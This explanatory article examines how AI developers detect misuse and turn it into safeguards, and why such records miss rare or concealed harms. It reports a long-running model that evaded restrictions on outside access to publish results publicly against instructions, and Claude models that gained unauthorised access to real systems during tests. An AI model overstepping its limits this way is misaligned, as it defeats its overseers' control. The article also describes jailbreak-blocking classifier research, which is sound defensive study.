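# Blind spots of learning safety lessons only from observed misuse

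## How observed misuse becomes a safeguard

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their AI models on servers they control, so they can see, within limits, how people use the models. Some people use them to defraud strangers, break into computer networks or spread propaganda. Both companies employ staff who look for these users, close their accounts and try to make the abuse harder to repeat. The practice is about as old as commercial access to large language models. OpenAI began letting outside developers use its GPT-3 model in June 2020, and by the time it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3.

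Observed misuse is harmful use of an AI system that someone has detected and identified as harmful. The record is all the observed misuse available to learn from, found in usage logs, banned accounts, public incident databases, and abuse reports (developers' published accounts of misuse they detected and disrupted). Incident-driven mitigation means choosing or designing safeguards in response to cases in the record. It fits naturally with iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models in steps and using what happens to make the next release safer. OpenAI defended this policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*, arguing that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

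### Misuse by people and unwanted actions by models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend, and from mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it. A further category, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many agents when no single one is at fault.

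Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. This falls outside the definition of misuse because no malicious customer was involved. Developers learn from such incidents too, but they can find them by going back through the test transcripts. A record of misuse is harder to interpret than a record of test failures because fraudsters have reasons to stay unnoticed.

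Whether an incident counts as misuse does not depend on how much of the work the AI does. If a criminal picks the victims and AI agents carry out nearly all of the intrusion, it is still misuse.

### One scam operation, from tip to ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the sequence its investigators follow: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The company has to store usage data before any of these steps. OpenAI's practice is similar enough for one of its cases to illustrate the sequence. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The case is ordinary. *Scam operations* (2025) had already described how OpenAI disrupted networks that likely originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, all within three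 months.

#### Logging

The developer stores requests and answers in a log that it can search for a limited time. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic keeps such a log because the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it cannot connect them. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven years.

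Some business customers have contracts under which the developer retains none of their data. Anthropic has announced an alternative in which the customer stores the data, Anthropic's automated systems scan it, and any warnings go to the customer's own staff. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. The Cambodian operators had ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI's investigators could read conversations in which scammers discussed individual victims losing thousands of dollars.

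#### Flagging

At this step the developer has far more text than people could read, and needs a much shorter list of accounts and conversations for them to examine. Most of the sorting is done by classifiers, which are automated filters that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each instructed or trained to spot a particular kind of violation, and several can monitor the same conversation. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless use.

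A single conversation may not reveal misuse, however. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud case where this mattered. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 users. The studio's standing instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged.

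Flags also come from people. OpenAI accepts reports from users and other outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* page, and Anthropic's investigators watch hacker forums and messaging platforms. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which the network was using to contact some of its targets.

#### Investigation and attribution

A flag indicates only suspected misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case on for closer review or dismiss it. Harmful use is recorded as observed misuse only if a reviewer recognises it. If a reviewer mistakes a scam for romance fiction, it goes unrecorded as misuse, even though the developer may have had the full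 text on file.

The investigators described the Cambodian network's methods in detail. Operators made contact using invented personas, built up emotional pressure and then asked for deposits, fees or fines. They generated images of forged passports and legal notices. Some users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, which suggested links to human trafficking. OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Cambodia and that the network was likely operating in or around the city of Poipet.

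The harm was much harder to establish than the method. OpenAI judged from the scammers' own messages that the operation may have interacted with hundreds of targets. It could not verify the losses the scammers mentioned, and the total remains unknown.

#### Disruption

The investigators' findings then lead to enforcement. OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the same people to return, and passed indicators to industry partners and authorities. Indicators are traces, such as web domains or network addresses, that let another company recognise the same actor. Enforcement can also be milder. Anthropic can warn a user, or add instructions during a conversation to steer the model away from a harmful answer.

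Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In that period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. The total includes accounts banned for breaches of Anthropic's terms other than scams and cyberattacks, such as use from countries where the company does not offer its service.

#### Strengthening

Findings from a case can lead a developer to change its classifiers, the model's training, its written rules or the product itself. Public evidence for this step is uneven. OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network mentions no new classifier or policy change. The company says in general terms that it strengthens its models, detection methods and review processes in response to observed usage, emerging risks and expert advice.

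Anthropic has linked some of its safeguards to specific cases of misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity and added a new detection method. After finding another criminal selling ransomware written with Claude's help, it added ways to detect when users upload, modify or generate malware.

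Observed misuse has also shaped usage rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) included cases of a novice who built malware beyond their own skill and an actor who tried to access strangers' security cameras. A few months later, the company's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited that report when it added a section on prohibited attacks against computers and networks. Models' growing ability to act on their own was another reason for the change.

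Training is the least visible way to turn observed misuse into a safeguard. Anthropic's safeguards staff can ask the teams who train Claude to adjust the reward model, which scores answers during training and so determines which behaviour the training reinforces. The 2026 abuse report describes a case that called for a change like this. Claude at first refused to help a user connected with Chinese public security write a report on people to suppress, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens. Anthropic says it is incorporating the findings into training and new safeguards.

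These examples show that cases of misuse lead to changes. They are weaker evidence that the changes work, since a company that has just built a classifier cannot yet know how much misuse it will catch.

#### Sharing

Most cases end with a ban that the public never hears about. Developers publish a few in abuse reports, but they don't choose them at random. Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says the cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Developers also share findings privately, and one company's finding can prompt another to investigate. OpenAI's case began this way, with the lead from WhatsApp.

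### Safeguards that do not wait for a case

These companies do more than add safeguards in response to incidents. For the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons, Anthropic works from threat models before it releases a system. A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Testers use it to measure uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than without it. An AI system that only repeats what a malicious chemist already knows gives that chemist little uplift, even if the answer looks alarming. Anthropic also estimates uplift for misuse it has caught, by assessing what AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the operation.

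The method also works for mundane abuse. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, and so before any customer could use the tool to send spam, it built new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Anthropic lists threat modelling and testing by outside experts among its regular techniques, along with policy and classifier updates based on how people use its models. The dispute is therefore over how much safeguards should rely on observed misuse.

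### The weak claim and the strong claim

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a given act of misuse ends up in the record. The weak claim is that d is less than one, so the record is incomplete. This is hard to dispute, and OpenAI effectively conceded it in 2022 when it asked what kinds of safety incidents it might still be failing to detect and anticipate.

An incomplete record of misuse can still show how much each type contributes to total harm, provided the developer detects every type at the same rate. Suppose that a year brings 1,000 scam operations that each do one unit of harm and five attacks that each do 400. The attacks account for 2,000 of the 3,000 units, or two thirds. If the detection rate d is 0.4 for both, the developer can expect to catch about 400 scams and two attacks. The attacks would then account for 800 of the 1,200 units of harm it detects, which is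 also two thirds.

Now let d stay at 0.4 for scams and fall to 0.05 for attacks, perhaps because the attackers are more careful. The chance that the developer catches none of the five is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, about 77%. In that likely event its record consists entirely of scams. If it divides its effort according to the harm it has seen, it spends nothing on the source of two thirds of the damage. (A sensible developer would also ask how much each safeguard can achieve, which the example leaves out.)

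The strong claim is that real records tend to leave out the worst misuse, because misuse that is rare, severe or well concealed goes unrecorded more often than misuse that is common, mild or careless. If so, developers who build safeguards from these records would put too much effort into common, mild or careless misuse and too little into the kinds that are missing. Rare misuse can be missing even when nobody conceals it, because a record cannot include a kind of attack that nobody has tried yet.

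The strong claim could be wrong about detection. Anthropic's investigators deliberately study the most severe misuse, and if they and others search hardest for it, d might rise with severity. The claim could also be wrong about allocation, because a skewed record does little damage if developers use threat models rather than past cases to decide how to guard against the worst harms.

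## What real misuse has taught that prediction missed

Developers who build safeguards before any misuse occurs have to guess who will abuse a model and how. Some of their guesses have been wrong, and they found out only once people were using the model. Developers can correct such mistakes even from a badly skewed record of misuse. A developer that catches one scam in ten will misjudge how common scams are, but every scam it confirms shows that somebody uses the model that way. The exception is the occasional harmless user whom a reviewer mistakes for a criminal.

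### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI had been studying the malicious use of AI since 2018, including in its work on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It focused particularly on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and worked with outside experts to demonstrate the danger. By the time customers began using its models, OpenAI had aimed its guidelines and detection systems at the misuse it expected, such as misleading political text written with GPT-3 and malicious software written with Codex, its programming model.

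The hundreds of actors OpenAI went on to stop had a much wider range of purposes. Some used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products, and others to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had failed to anticipate some of this misuse, and had anticipated other kinds but not how prevalent they would be. It had also taken longer to deal with some cases because it had no clear policy on them.

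Some misuse came through products that look harmless. The game AI Dungeon used GPT-3 to generate stories from what players typed. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were steering it into stories that sexualised children, and OpenAI asked the game's developer, Latitude, to act immediately. Someone listing dangers with propaganda in mind would have had little reason to look at a game.

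OpenAI also found that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. The benchmarks used prompts that differed in style from those of real users, and left out kinds of output that accompanied misuse in practice, such as erotic content. OpenAI built its own tests and classifiers, then used the classifiers to filter the training data for later models.

This doesn't show that influence operations were rare, because OpenAI published no count of each type of misuse, and bulk spammers may be easier to notice than a careful propagandist. The safe conclusion is that OpenAI's list of dangers was incomplete, and that the company found the missing ones by watching what customers did.

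### The cap on output length

OpenAI also turned out to be wrong about a safeguard. It had limited the length of text GPT-3 could generate because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A model that could produce such articles in seconds seemed clearly useful to propagandists.

OpenAI then ran a pilot study with a small number of customers to find out when it could safely allow longer text. Restricting the length had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk might come from short text that amplifies misleading content or draws attention to it, which a length limit does not prevent.

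Later cases support part of this revised view. One operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) mainly targeted Americans with short comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity costs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an actor who had ChatGPT write batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram. But propagandists still produced long articles. An Iranian operation used OpenAI's tools to write and translate them, and an Israeli company called STOIC produced both articles and comments, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). The format may matter less than either theory assumed. Some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and OpenAI concluded that using AI-generated content was probably not the decisive factor.

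The pilot therefore gave OpenAI good reason to stop relying on the cap. It was much weaker evidence that short text is more dangerous, because customers who agree to join a pilot are unlikely to include many professional propagandists. Still, without the pilot, OpenAI could have kept inconveniencing its customers with a limit that prevented very little.

### Failures that testing missed

A more recent example is a useful parallel, though it involves a model's own unwanted actions rather than misuse. OpenAI had tested the model in advance, and staff then found problems that the tests had missed.

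OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave a limited group of staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and monitored the results. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When it met a technical restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way past, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case it was instructed to report its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access and then published them on a public website.

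OpenAI's existing controls judged one action at a time, so they were poorly suited to catching a series of steps by the model that each looked acceptable but together led to something its user would not have approved. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can halt it.

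OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the replays were few and the model did not necessarily repeat its original behaviour in them.

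OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The same should hold for misuse, where users also try things that testers did not think of. Few fraudsters, though, would be as open as the model was in one of these failures, when it stated in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning that it was working around a control.

### From one attack to a whole family

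Incident-driven mitigation would be of little use if it stopped only exact repeats of past cases. Researchers have studied whether it also stops variants mostly with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole family after seeing a few examples, instead of hoping for a defence that resists every jailbreak.

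The researchers built a benchmark from six known attack strategies. For each strategy, the defence could learn from a handful of successful attacks, and in the hardest setting from only one. A single example is too little to train on, so they had another language model write imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. They added harmless queries, trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and placed it in front of the model they were protecting. Then they ran new attacks, some using the same strategies and others using variants that were not in the classifier's training data.

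With one example per strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three protected models. For unseen variants, the factor was more than 15. Much of the benefit came from the imitations. A classifier trained without them let through about 12% of all the attacks, compared with about 1.3% for one trained on the full set. The model refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. A simpler defence, which filtered prompts by matching text patterns, also did well on familiar attacks but much less well on the variants.

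The researchers made the variants themselves by modifying the same six strategies, so the experiment shows little about how the classifier would handle an entirely new kind of attack. No one looked for weak points in the finished classifier either. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to evade it.

Anthropic later tried the method on attacks that people had devised. It took about 16,000 prompts from an exercise in which it had invited outsiders to break its safeguards, and split them by date. Training on imitations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. This test is fairer than a benchmark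 of modified attacks, but both halves came from the same exercise, and criminals who depend on a jailbreak for their income may be more persistent than invited participants.

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has used a related method in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for harmful requests the company's classifier missed, generates similar examples and retrains the classifier on them. In about two months it closed 14 of 15 new gaps. Those that were timed took 16 to 24 hours each, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the company's old manual process. The share of requests for help with gambling that the classifier caught rose from 43% to 99%. The system failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that generate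 its examples are weak in such languages.

Defences of this kind can get in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a set of advanced science questions, mostly about biology, up from 17.9%. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers, rather than criminals, alerted it to a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flags more harmless programming work.

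### When past cases are a good guide

Learning from incidents works best when they are frequent, visible, survivable and similar to future ones. The successes above met most of these conditions, but it is easier to see why each condition matters in cases that don't meet it.

How closely past misuse resembles future misuse depends on how fast attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a dataset of jailbreaks from 2023 and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining a detector every week, with its own judgements as labels, cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3% while wrongly flagging only one harmless prompt in a thousand. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. The researchers found that such a detector fails against completely new attacks, and they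 assumed that attackers would not adapt to it, though real attackers may. The cap on output length was also based on dissimilar cases, because OpenAI had drawn its prediction from real influence operations, where people had written everything themselves.

The number of cases a developer needs depends on how it will use them. Peng and colleagues could train a useful classifier from one example of each strategy. Sangfor's system flags an unfamiliar type of harmful request for human review only after it has found a cluster of at least 30. Suppose people misuse a model in some new way 75 times a year. A developer that detects each case with probability 0.4 can expect to find 30 by the end of the year, while one that detects each with probability 0.05 can expect to find about four. If an attack happens only five times a year, even a developer that catches every instance would need six years to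 collect 30. Customers or researchers can report a problem sooner, but then the developer is relying on them instead of its own detector.

A defence that can learn from a single example of misuse still can't prevent the harm that example causes. Peng and colleagues said that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial harm. Anthropic uses rapid response as one of several defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give the company time to find and fix the jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a small amount of help.

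Pausing a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had published, but other researchers had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries on the same benchmark cited them. The leaked results described a better way to train a small language model. If they had been instructions for a weapon, the pause would have come too late to keep others from seeing them.

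Anthropic restricted biology questions without waiting for a first case of misuse, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a less capable model. Two months later it had refined the classifier with advice from experts, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the diversions by about 85% in testing. In the meantime, many legitimate users got a worse service.

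Visibility is the hardest condition for developers to check. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Ming and colleagues tested a rival system, AdaptiveGuard, that retrains itself only when a prompt looks unusual. It never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the prompts looked like ordinary text, so it never learned to block them. Sangfor itself mostly hears about this sort of harm from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. If no customer notices and no detector reacts, the developer has nothing to learn from and no sign that anything is missing. In 2022 OpenAI asked which incidents it was still failing to detect, and no developer can answer that question from its own record alone.

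## Which misuse reaches the record

A case of misuse that fails at any step from logging to sharing goes no further. Logging is possible only if the person uses a model that somebody monitors. Finally, the finding must reach people who can act on it, whether colleagues, other companies or the public.

The detection probability d is the product of the chances that a case passes each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. The table uses invented chances for an ordinary scam and for a severe, carefully hidden operation.

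| Filter | Ordinary scam | Severe, concealed operation |
|---|---|---|
| The model is one that somebody monitors | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The developer retains the content | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Something flags it | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| A reviewer recognises it | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Someone shares the finding | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection probability d | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Each filter stops at most three quarters of the severe operations that reach it, but only one in fifty gets through all of them to the record. In the earlier example of a year with 1,000 scams and five severe operations, the expected record is 400 scams and 0.1 severe operations. The true ratio of 200 to 1 appears in the record as 4,000 to 1, because d, the share of cases that reach the record, is 20 times higher for scams.

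With an expected count of 0.1 severe operations, the record would contain none in about 90% of such years. Anyone who knew d could correct the scam count by dividing 400 by 0.4, which gives the true 1,000. The same correction for severe operations is right on average over many years but badly wrong in any particular year, because it gives zero when no case is recorded and 50 when one is.

The example assumes that people hide severe misuse better than they hide scams. But severity can also raise d, because investigators may search hardest for the most serious cases, and a crime with many victims gives police and journalists more reason to ask how it happened. Even then, they may solve the crime without learning that a model helped.

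### Wald and the missing bombers

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed a filter. The usual example is Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the popular story, American officers noticed that returning bombers had most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armour the fuselage. Wald told them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there had not come back.

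In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. The surviving sources are a set of technical memoranda by Wald and some brief recollections by W. Allen Wallis, who also belonged to the group. Wallis later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised methods to account for the planes that never returned. It is therefore plausible that Wald and the military disagreed, though the confrontation between them may be invented.

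*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a set of memoranda written in 1943, works through a hypothetical mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Nobody can inspect the other 41. Wald assumes that enemy fire downed all of them and that each hit was equally likely to bring a plane down, however many hits the plane had already taken.

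Let q be the chance that a plane survives one hit. Only a fraction q² of the planes that take two hits will get home, so each plane that returns with two hits stands for 1/q² planes that took two. In all, 160 planes were hit, which gives an equation with one unknown:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85. Wald then compared parts of the plane. The engines made up 27% of the exposed area, so they should have taken about that share of the hits, but they had only 39 of the 202 hits on the returning planes, or 19%. Wald calculated from this shortfall that a hit on an engine would bring down the plane 39% of the time. The fuselage had 78 hits, twice as many as the engines, and a hit there would bring down the plane only 5% of the time. In another memorandum, Wald noted that results like these could guide the placement of armour, which is the closest the memoranda come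 to the advice in the story.

In a record of misuse, the "survivors" are the operations that somebody caught. A developer that puts its safeguards wherever it has the most cases may be making the same mistake as armouring planes where the returning ones were hit most. Wald knew how many planes had set out, so he knew how many were missing and could estimate where the hits should have fallen. A developer does not know how many operations used its model unnoticed, so the comparison gives it a reason to distrust its record but no way to correct it.

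### Why most flags for rare misuse are false

A severe case can get lost even if nobody tries to hide it, because its base rate, or how common such cases are in the whole population, is low. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten entries. If an alarm flags every intrusive entry and one in 100,000 harmless entries, about 66% of its alerts are real. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless entries, the figure falls to about 2%.

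The alarm's detection rate matters much less. If it flags only 70% of the intrusive entries, and still wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, 58% of its alerts are real. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

AI developers have far more text to search. Suppose that users hold a billion conversations, ten of which involve severe misuse. A filter that catches 90% of the severe cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would produce nine true alerts and about a million false ones. Reviewers who spent a minute on each alert would need more than 16,000 hours. For half of the alerts to be true, the filter could wrongly flag only about nine of the billion conversations.

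The same filter would be quite useful against scams. If a million of the billion conversations were scams and the filter caught 90% of them, nearly half of its scam alerts would be true. A developer with few reviewers would sensibly assign them to the scam alerts first. Rarity can therefore lower d without any effort by the attacker.

These figures assume the developer reviews every alert separately. It can do much better by reviewing accounts. Suppose the billion conversations come from ten million accounts with 100 conversations each, and one account produced all ten severe ones. The developer reviews an account only after three of its conversations have triggered the filter. If false alarms occur at random, about 1,550 harmless accounts will reach that threshold, which is few enough for reviewers to examine. The attacker's account will almost certainly reach it too.

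In practice, though, false alarms are not random. A toxicology student may trigger the same filter every day for a term. The rule also fails if the ten severe conversations come from ten different accounts, unless the developer can link those accounts through its logs.

A second signal helps in a similar way. If the developer acts only when two independent signals agree, and each has the error rates above, it gets about eight true alerts and 1,000 false ones. The signals might be the text of a conversation and how the account was paid for. Two classifiers trained on the same examples would help less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

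Tips from outside raise the base rate among the accounts searched. If a lead like the one from WhatsApp narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, one of which belongs to the scammers, a filter with these error rates will probably flag the scammers' account and about one harmless account.

Gathering more evidence takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting works well against a scam that runs for months, but someone who needs only a few answers may have them before even a rapid response.

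### The "cyber special operations" case

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that took place almost entirely out of the company's sight. OpenAI learned about it from one ChatGPT account, which it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The six-part plan included posting negative comments, emailing Japanese politicians complaints from fake accounts in the names of foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it, and the user stopped.

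At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six planned topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and named hashtags that the operators claimed to have launched.

OpenAI's investigators searched for these hashtags and found one on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes that accused Takaichi of links to the far right. The memes did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Few people saw them. The most popular one on Pixiv had 108 views, and the campaign's YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. The investigators may have missed some material, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

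The campaign against Takaichi was a small part of what the user wrote about. The user mostly used the account to edit regular reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. Operators had spread a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian and posed as US immigration officials to warn another dissident that their public statements were illegal. One report claimed that 300 people were doing this work in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI inferred that China had at least hundreds of staff running thousands of fake accounts.

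The operators had their own AI models. According to the user, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without its developer seeing how it is used. The teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents.

An official's reports on their own unit may not be reliable. OpenAI could match some claims to public evidence. For example, the news service Voice of America had reported on the false claims of Jie's death in 2023. OpenAI could not confirm the use of local models, and said it could neither prove nor disprove the rest. The reports were not uniformly boastful. In one, the user recorded that fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

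Without the requests for editing, OpenAI's logs would have contained only a request for a plan and a refusal. A reviewer could reasonably have recorded an attempted influence operation that the model's safeguards had stopped, because the logs would have looked the same if the user had given up. They would not have shown the 300 operators, the local models or the campaign that followed, because that work did not go through a model OpenAI could monitor.

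Lyngaas reported in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that OpenAI described the user as treating ChatGPT like a diary. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) described the operation as unusual and quoted OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo on how much it revealed about China's strategy.

Later cases suggest that this kind of luck is fairly common. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the Chinese operators who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices also had ChatGPT edit their work reports. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*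 (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Yet OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on a six-point impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also has a section on internal reporting by an Iranian operation.

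These cases count against a simple version of the strong claim. A large operation can be easier to detect than a small one because its staff have superiors who expect reports, while a person working alone has less reason to describe a finished operation to a chatbot.

### Misuse of models that nobody monitors

When OpenAI published a set of cases in June 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that such reports would be informative only briefly, because within a year attackers would run models on their own computers (Schneier, 2025). This was too pessimistic, since a year later OpenAI was still catching Chinese operators who used ChatGPT, and it could not tell why they had chosen an American model over a Chinese one. But the new cases are also subject to survivorship bias. OpenAI can only catch the operators who stay, so the cases don't measure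 how many have left.

Misuse that takes place entirely on a downloaded model never appears in a developer's logs, but it can still reach the public record if somebody sees the result. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from two public databases, many of which involved fake pornographic images of real people. Every "nudification" tool they could identify was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. These incidents reached the record without any developer's monitoring because people could see the images. But someone who uses a local model to profile dissidents or plan an attack produces nothing that the target would recognise as AI output.

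### What incident databases leave out

Public databases depend heavily on journalists. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles and other public reports, which editors review. The database's founders took inspiration from aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish what they find. AI has no equivalent teams, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that companies seldom supply the missing detail. After the database began collecting responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

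Companies also rarely report incidents to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues also warned that databases based on media coverage overrepresent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies.

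Journalists write about events that readers will find striking and can understand. Li and colleagues therefore expected deepfake impersonations to be overrepresented, and unauthorised use of AI at work or university to be underrepresented because people conceal it. Harms that build up slowly are also likely to be missing, since the databases define an incident as a single event. Malicious use was the most common cause in their data, with 198 cases, or about 40%, but its share of the actual harm from generative AI could be different.

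Incident databases even differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles automatically. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it can split one long-running story into several incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it has. The registry's largest block of cases comes from a single research website, and few people report safeguards that worked. *The Agent Incident Registry* therefore warns against using any of its counts to estimate how common incidents are.

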